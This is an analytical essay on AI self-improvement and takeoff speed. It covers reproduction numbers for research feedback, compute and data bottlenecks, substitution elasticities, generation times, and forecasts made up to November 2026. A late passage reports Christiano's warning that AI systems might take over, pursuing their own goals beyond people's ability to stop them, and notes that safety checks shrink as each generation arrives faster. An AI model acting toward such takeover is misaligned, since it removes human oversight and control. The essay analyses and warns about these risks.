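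### Measuring the loop itself

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that speed is the wrong thing to measure and proposes a reproduction number instead. The idea comes from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev's number for AI divides the research productivity that an improvement adds by the productivity lost because further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

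In Burtsev's basic model, a company that buys more chips or hires more people progresses faster, but its reproduction number stays the same. Rapid progress is therefore "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that improvement feeds on itself. A loop's reproduction number can pass 1 long before anyone notices, because improvements grow very slowly at 1.01. The number can also fall back below 1 as the remaining discoveries get harder, so even a correct measurement is out of date after a few generations of models.

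Studying a single company can miss part of the feedback loop. Suppose two rival companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. Each improvement at either company leads to 0.7 of a similar improvement in its own next generation and 0.4 of one at its rival. The return within each company is below 1, but the total across both is 1.1.

A good test would give comparable research teams the same computing power but AI models from successive generations, then compare how much each team discovered. Those measurements would replace the self-reports behind the 9 per cent estimate. To estimate r, the company running the test would also have to publish how much research effort each further doubling of efficiency took. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and computing power that teams receive, which would be expensive, or using AI labour in the experiment to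 reduce the cost. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" can't replace this test, because a loop with a product of about 0.67 could meet it without ever producing runaway acceleration. By Cotra's account, the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI automation plausibly explain the difference.

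## Could a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement stop the loop?

The loop could stall even if the returns to research are high enough for an explosion. The measure r combines all research effort into a single quantity, but AI would increase the amount of thinking much faster than the computing power, data and human judgement that research also needs. Whether a shortage of any of these stops the loop depends on how well AI labour can substitute for it.

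### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. They are complements if neither is much use alone. For example, an airline with one plane gains little by hiring ten more pilots. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. The inputs replace each other easily if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output.

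A common formula for combining research labour L and experiment compute K, with equal weight on each, is

research effort = (½L^s + ½K^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

In this example, labour (L) and compute (K) both start at 1, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, s is −1 and research effort rises from 1 to 1/(½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1) = 1.98, slightly less than double. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, and research effort rises to 10. If σ is 2, it rises to about 30.

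| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a case like the 0.83 row. There, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times faster. But at that pace a year's progress would take about 12 days, so a ceiling on the speedup can still be too high to be reassuring.

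The ceiling also rises as companies buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At σ = 0.5, research effort with abundant AI labour would grow at the same rate. Progress would then depend on the supply of hardware, which could slow down. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

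### What AI companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the mix of compute and staff that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. In the model, each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises the ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent.

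They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they measured compute in raw calculations, σ came out at 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they measured it by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest model, σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

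The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest model needs a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. A company that spends more on compute in these years could equally be replacing people with cheap calculations or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

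The data are too poor to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, which would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it.

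The evidence is mixed. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, and if σ for raw compute were far below 1, the extra chips should have become nearly useless without many more researchers to use them. But allowing for the size of the largest model completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

If σ is above 1, a fully automated loop on fixed hardware accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if discoveries make later ones so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible.

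The middle case, σ = 1, is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies goes on compute. A 1 per cent rise in labour then adds only a third of 1 per cent to research effort, so the effective return to research is a third of r. This puts all their estimates below the threshold.

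### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Eth and Davidson of Forethought accept that fixed computing power would slow the loop, but they expect AI researchers to find ways around it. Their main argument is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. They estimate that language models become twice as efficient, both to train and to run, about every six months. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the compute bottleneck no longer affects the calculation.

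Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips only if the experiments can stay the same size while the models improve. A company that finds a better algorithm usually trains a better model on the same chips instead of the old model at half the price. An experiment close to the new model's size then takes up as much hardware as before. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic progress therefore doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run.

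Much then depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, researchers can run 1,000 tests with the compute for one full-size run. But if the ratio stays at a thousandth, this only raises the starting rate of progress and doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To affect acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

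More labour can also go into choosing and designing experiments. Suppose one experiment in 20 now produces a useful result, and better planning raises that to one in five. The same chips then produce four times as many useful results. This gain has a limit too, because planning can raise the rate to at most 20 times the original, when every experiment is useful.

Running AI researchers on less compute also frees up some hardware. If half of a company's chips run AI researchers and each researcher comes to need half as much compute, the same workforce needs only a quarter of the company's chips. The share left for experiments rises from half to three-quarters, a gain of 50 per cent. Even if the researchers needed no compute at all, experiments would get only twice their original amount. Neither careful planning nor spare chips can therefore keep up with a workforce that grows without limit.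 Experiments would also have to keep using less compute or becoming more informative.

### Improvements that need large models

Small experiments are a poor guide if some ideas show most of their value only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of such ideas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and adding published estimates for the rest still gave less than 100.

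Two changes whose benefits grow with scale could explain most of the gap. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the difference is 352-fold. The other change was a better rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text, which reduced the computation needed by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

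The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, so a small error in the trend would become a large one. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues had also checked whether newer algorithms benefit more from scale and found a negligible effect. But they inferred this from published models, and newer models generally also had larger training budgets, which makes the effects of algorithm and scale hard to separate. Training both designs under the same conditions, as Gundlach and colleagues did, is a better test.

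Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how a shortage of computing power could stop the loop. In it, capability equals the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 lifts capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T increases. In this example, a software loop on fixed hardware would run for a while and then stop, however many AI researchers it had.

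Under scale dependence, large companies could still make substantial progress on the chips they already own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, notes that in this case the gain from new algorithms at a fixed budget could be much greater when the budget is large. Another discovery as valuable as the transformer could therefore improve efficiency hundreds of times without new hardware, but it would be difficult to find with small tests. The earlier, 2020 version of the budget rule recommended too little text for large models, partly because the researchers had derived it from small ones.

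### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model-building much faster than others. This could produce the kind of "growth spurt" that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which progress is rapid until it stalls on the parts that are hard to improve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs 100 units, 90 for processes that AI can improve and 10 for one that it can't. AI halves the cost of the first group every month. The total falls to 55 after one month, then to 32.5, 21, 16, 13 and 11. In the first three months the cost falls by almost four-fifths, which looks like the start of an explosion. In the sixth month it falls by only about a tenth, and it can't go below 10 while the remaining process stays the same. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve that process.

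A spurt can also end because an easy part has little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as when making a finished model run faster. New architectures, the basic designs of networks, take far more resources to check, but the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from a new architecture. Anthropic's doubled pace could be an early stage of lasting acceleration, but a temporary speedup would produce much the same test scores over a year.

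### Running short of data

A company with unlimited chips and AI researchers could still lack the right data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Some of these gains are hard to repeat, since a company can remove the worst web pages from its training text only once. Companies may find it easier to keep producing data for the later stages of training, in which models practise tasks and receive scores, because AI systems could help design the tasks.

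There is also evidence that data will not be a serious limit. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as enlarging the dataset, because models learn more from the same text. If that continues, researchers could respond to a shortage of data by finding methods that need less of it.

AI can most easily produce its own data for tasks where a machine can check the answer. A test can show within seconds whether a model has written faster code, but the results of business advice may take months to appear, and even then it will be unclear whether the advice caused them. AI research includes both kinds of task, but every experiment produces new data about what works. A data shortage therefore threatens the wider abilities of AI systems more than it threatens the research loop. The loop could still go wrong if it improved models only at the tasks their developer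 can score.

### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" for the ability to pick good questions and recognise which results matter. More chips can't supply it if only people have it. In the model by Tadepalli, if AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing power, total research can be at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff would achieve alone. Here σ measures how easily one task replaces another, and it lies between 0 and 1.

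| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace each other (σ = 0) | Limit if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Human judgement constrains the loop severely while people still do half the tasks, but only weakly once they do 1 per cent. The forecast therefore depends on how soon AI acquires taste, and the evidence is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and making a good decision within a project is easier than choosing which project to start. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one study in which AI-generated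 research ideas were rated highly alongside human ones, and another in which AI systems working alone showed weaknesses in both taste and execution.

Computing power and good judgement about which experiments to run can partly replace each other. A team with too few chips to test every idea has to guess well which ones are worth testing. AI labour could make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments, but only if AI has the judgement that its critics say it lacks.

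### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage, which covers algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. METR said it wasn't confident in this assessment and might have missed something important, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't check what changed METR's mind or how close any input was to running short.

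Even if METR is right, its finding doesn't show that progress will accelerate, because progress can continue for a year without speeding up. Nor does it show that the loop could sustain itself on fixed hardware, because Anthropic keeps adding computing power. The list also leaves out human judgement.

### An experiment on labour and compute

The most useful test would be the randomised trial of labour and computing power that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Ho and Whitfill also call for randomised compute budgets.

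The differences in labour have to be large. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.46-fold if σ is 2 and 1.33-fold if it is 0.5, and few trials could tell these apart. Asking managers what they would achieve with twice the staff would cost less but has the same problem. Increasing labour a hundredfold would raise research effort about 30-fold if σ is 2 and about 2-fold if it is 0.5, which is a clear difference. A company could not hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents.

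Some teams should get a hundred times as much of both inputs. If they make little more progress than the other teams, the obstacle is the difficulty of doing research in parallel, not a shortage of computing power. The trial also has to last long enough for the agents to use up the easy improvements. Finally, the company should test whether discoveries from small experiments still work in a much larger model. Ho and Whitfill warn that testing at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few organisations can afford.

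## How fast would the change be?

If neither diminishing returns nor scarce inputs stop the loop, takeoff could still last months or decades. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2047 predicts an early but slow takeoff, while someone who expects both in 2060 predicts a late but fast one.

Speed also differs from suddenness. Progress is sudden, or discontinuous, if it jumps far above its earlier trend in a single step. Suppose a company's models double in ability after twelve months, then after six, then after three. Progress is fast by the end, but anyone who tests the models regularly can see the pace rising. A jump would come without that warning, even if progress were slow afterwards.

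### One project or many

The best-known debate about takeoff took place in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky shared at the time. They disagreed about whether a single project could leave everyone else behind. People often remember the debate as being about speed, but Hanson also expected very fast growth, with a world economy that might double every few weeks.

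Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the last few insights that AI needs, and that its system would then improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was more powerful than the rest of the world. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The team added layers for weeks without a self-sustaining reaction, and then one more layer was enough to start one.

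Hanson answered that an AI's ability comes mostly from many pieces of knowledge and many tools, not from a few insights. No team can produce all of these better than the rest of the world, so projects buy, copy and steal improvements and advance together. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools to make its own staff better at building tools. It invented the mouse, but other organisations took up its ideas and it never pulled ahead of the industry.

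The dispute is about how much progress comes from a few large insights, and how easily one project can use another's improvements. Events since 2008 partly support each side. Language models need an enormous amount of human writing and more computing power than a small team can afford, and several companies have stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would expect. But Hanson had also defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Developers got much further with a learning method that works for almost any subject, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

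METR's assessment of Anthropic is also ambiguous. Improvement in the company's test scores has sped up more than in the field's, so it may be pulling ahead or only catching up. Anthropic fears that the redacted evidence would help competitors. This suggests that its methods would work at other companies, as Hanson would predict, but also that secrecy can slow their spread.

Acceleration can widen a lead even if nobody has a special insight. Suppose a rival stays six months behind the leading company, which at today's pace is half a year of progress. If both companies speed up tenfold, the same six months equal five years of progress at today's pace. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A fast takeoff could therefore lead to the dominance that Yudkowsky feared, even if Hanson is right about where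 improvements come from.

### A test based on world output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the recent rate of about 3 per cent, output takes more than 23 years to double.

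Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly useful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still very useful, because so many people are trying. Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees seems to count against this, since a modest change in the brain led to an enormous change in power. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers constantly work on usefulness, so they are less likely to stumble on a huge improvement they could have made earlier.

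The word "slow" is misleading here. Without depreciation, output on David Roodman's curve reaches infinity, but the curve still counts as a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling ends about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano's slow takeoff also changes the world sooner in one respect, because weaker AI systems have large effects before superintelligence arrives.

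The test works badly if the economy is slow to use new technology. An AI company could develop superintelligence while hospitals and builders still worked much as before. Economic output would barely have changed, even though the most dangerous part of takeoff might already be over.

### How often technologies jump

Past technologies give some idea of how common sudden progress is. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). They found ten events that each clearly added, in one step, more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another five clearly added between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more were smaller or harder to establish.

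The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which let people send a message across the ocean without waiting for a ship, and the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. The steamship *Great Eastern* is on the list because its builders made it far larger than any earlier ship.

Large jumps do happen, but rarely. The study's ten examples probably overstate how common they are, because the researchers looked mainly at technologies where someone already suspected a jump. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but the study found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

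AI capabilities could jump for the same reason ship size did. Anthropic's own index suggested that Mythos had brought about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought an unusually large increase in training computation was one of the more plausible explanations. Such an increase makes future abilities arrive sooner, but the company can't keep repeating it, so a single jump is weak evidence that progress will stay fast.

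### Two models of takeoff

Tom Davidson tried to estimate the length of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He started the clock when AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and stopped it when AI could do all of them. His model uses "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and makes three main assumptions:

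- Enough effective compute in training produces AI that can do any cognitive task.
- Going from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks takes roughly 10,000 times as much of it.
- As AI becomes more useful, it attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and software.

If effective compute grew tenfold every year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years. If it grew tenfold in the first year and about 32-fold in each later year because AI was helping, three years would be enough. Davidson's overall judgement gave these probabilities:

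| Time from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% |

The size of the gap matters most and is the hardest part to estimate, and nobody can measure it until AI has crossed it. If growth holds steady at tenfold a year, a 100-fold gap takes two years and a millionfold gap takes six. Davidson expected superintelligence within about a year of full automation, so going from human-level AI to superintelligence is only the last part of the process he modelled.

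Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts later, once AI can do all AI research, and considers only software. They drew thousands of random combinations of three inputs, each from a range: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress (2 to 32 times), the returns to research (r), and how much software can still improve before reaching its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten).

They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of improvement in both chips and software at recent rates, although the model allows only software to improve.

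This result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software supplied half of recent progress, making software research eight times as productive would bring four years' worth of progress a year on fixed hardware, before any acceleration. That would exceed the three-year mark if the pace lasted, which depends on the returns to research. The percentages reflect two forecasters' judgements about uncertain inputs, and random sampling doesn't reduce that uncertainty. They still show that someone can take an intelligence explosion seriously and think its extreme versions unlikely.

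### The time it takes to go round the loop

In an equation such as dA/dt = A^p, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Ability that starts at a finite level and rises by a finite amount each round is still finite after any finite number of rounds. To reach infinity by a definite date, a system has to complete infinitely many rounds before then. It can do this if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, because all the rounds then fit into two years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they shrink towards zero too slowly. A million of them take about 14 years, and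 the total keeps rising without limit as more are added.

The size of each improvement matters little. If the rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough, adding the same amount each time produces infinite growth in a finite time.

Suppose each round doubles ability, and the first three rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months. The table compares the case where the time per round keeps halving with the case where it never falls below 3 months.

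| Months elapsed | Rounds keep halving | Rounds never take less than 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 24 | Infinite | 16 |
| 36 | – | 256 |

Ability rises 16-fold in two years with the three-month minimum, and without limit if there is no minimum. But the two cases are identical for the first 21 months, so Ord warns that results from a finite period can't show whether growth will explode in the strict sense. Growth is still very fast with the minimum, with ability rising another 16-fold in the third year.

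Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring generation times close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model within seconds, but these tools contribute only a small part of the model's research ability, so repeating this redesign should soon stop producing improvements. Better ways to train a model from scratch take months to develop and test. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

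He thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. At first, human researchers set the pace, and progress is ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, it levels off as the system approaches a limit of its hardware, algorithms or data. That limit could be far below the highest possible intelligence.

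A rising growth rate therefore does not show that growth is approaching infinity. Suppose a measure of ability rises by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level, but it never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since these would show how much faster the loop could still go.

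### What forecasters expected by November 2026

The most detailed story of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In a summary that one of them wrote for Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The scenario was not a median forecast. Kokotajlo later said that the team's expected dates were already later than 2027 when it came out.

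His group, now called the AI Futures Project, then moved its dates later, and then earlier again, within a year. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, the revised forecast for superintelligence was 2034.

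*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, getting from automated coding to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of about a year. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to roughly 75 per cent. By then, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

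METR's November report led to a much larger change in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff moved from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the update, the group also estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks some people are wrong to expect superintelligence that year.

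One forecaster moved their median by about three years because of a single report that was missing most of its best evidence. This may be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but such a large change can easily be reversed. If Anthropic's true speed-up is nearer 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for the change disappears.

Christiano's latest statements are more alarming. In November he told an audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months" (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, although he said that no quantitative model supports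 any particular number. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

Paul Christiano's forecast of the technology is separate from his estimate of the chance of takeover. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises the forecast as a one in three chance that, unless development slows, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano himself says there is "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything in that time.

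Superintelligence that soon would be hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff he expected in 2018, because world output would not have time to double over four years before it arrived. Output growth could still meet his test later, but only if the economy lagged years behind the technology.

These dates are early even among people who worry about AI takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of this small community still expects the extreme risks in a few years, not months. Ajeya Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is another outlier. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that Patel predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In the spring, before METR's report, Todd had expected something like an intelligence explosion in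 three to four years if existing trends continued, or in one to two if progress accelerated.

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests implied. This is important evidence against dates extrapolated from test scores, but it covers only a few months, and little of it comes from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. AI research could also speed up while AI still failed at many long tasks, as long as people did those tasks.

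Larger groups of experts have given later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers implied a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. On average, they gave it a chance of about 23 per cent.

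Both results predate most of the evidence for acceleration, and a late date doesn't imply a slow takeoff. In the 2023 survey, more than half the researchers who were asked and answered thought there was at least a roughly even chance of an intelligence explosion, defined as technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years, once AI did nearly all research. Many researchers evidently expected takeoff to be decades away but fast once it began.

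### Which conclusions need a fast takeoff

Superintelligence and a transformed economy could both come about without a fast takeoff. A slower takeoff even gives businesses more time to adopt each new system. Speed matters much more to the claim that one project will dominate, because a fast takeoff leaves rivals less time to copy the leading project's methods.

The conclusion that people will have little time to respond depends most on speed. Suppose a thorough safety test takes two months and a new law takes two years. If a company builds a new generation of models every year, the test fits between generations, and lawmakers are two generations behind when the law passes. If generations take three months, the test takes up two-thirds of the interval, and lawmakers are eight generations behind. Rodriguez makes the same point about Anthropic, where each faster round leaves less time to check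 that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

AI could also speed up some of the response. The systems that do AI research could look for flaws in new models, perhaps as quickly as they improve them. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the results, and elections, court cases and treaties would take about as long as they do now. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

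The time to respond may also end before anyone notices. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when AI is visibly in charge from an earlier "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Christiano fears that companies' methods of assessing risk are too immature to detect a problem in time. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray says that "enormous inertia in the real world" will delay complete societal change. That inertia offers little protection here, because it does little to slow research inside an AI company.

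The date a takeoff begins affects how long people have to prepare, and its speed affects how long they have to correct mistakes once it is under way. If a twenty-year takeoff began in 2027, governments would have had little time to prepare but could correct many of their mistakes along the way. They would have decades to prepare for a six-month takeoff that began in 2060, but nearly everything they needed would have to be in place before it started.

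## Would it transform the economy?

Even a fast takeoff inside AI companies could leave most of the economy as it was. Explosive growth means world output rising by about 30 per cent a year, which requires machines that can run farms, hospitals and building sites as well as AI experiments. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' models of AI that can do essentially all work. In these models, growth rises dramatically if machines take over production, including the production of more machines, even if they do no research, but it may not if they take over only research.

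In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI that is good only at finding better algorithms can accelerate AI research, but economic output depends on broad capability. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much it gains from each algorithmic improvement. In an invented example, successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. If those doublings raise broad capability by 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, its growth falls from 40 per cent a year to about 12 per cent. If the gains are instead 40, 36, 32 and 29 per cent, its growth rises above 80 per cent a year.

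Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while data on messier work may run short. But the two kinds of capability could improve together. A system optimised only for better test scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with messy work too.

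### When output can buy more workers

Adding ordinary machines brings diminishing returns because somebody has to operate them. In a standard growth model where workers earn 60 per cent of all income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by about a third. If machines could do every job, doubling them would double output.

Suppose a machine worker costs $60,000 and produces $60,000 worth of goods a year. If owners spend half of that output on new machines, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the machine workforce grows by 40 per cent a year without any new inventions. The human workforce no longer grows with output this way, because richer parents have had fewer children.

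The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what better technology adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Once machines do all the work, their number grows at the rate

s × A − δ

where A is what a machine produces in a year relative to its cost, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out. In the example, this is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1, or 40 per cent. If better technology doubles A, growth jumps to 90 per cent. Steady technical progress therefore makes growth accelerate, although output stays finite on every date. If machines also do the research, more machines bring faster progress, and output can reach infinity at a definite date. The same paper contains the main argument against this outcome, which is that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

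Rich countries have grown steadily for well over a century, even as they adopted electricity, antibiotics and computers. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argues that AI could speed up growth because machines that replace labour would let an economy turn extra output into extra workers and researchers, which none of those earlier inventions did.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. They left several questions open, including how strictly governments would regulate AI and whether production would run into physical bottlenecks.

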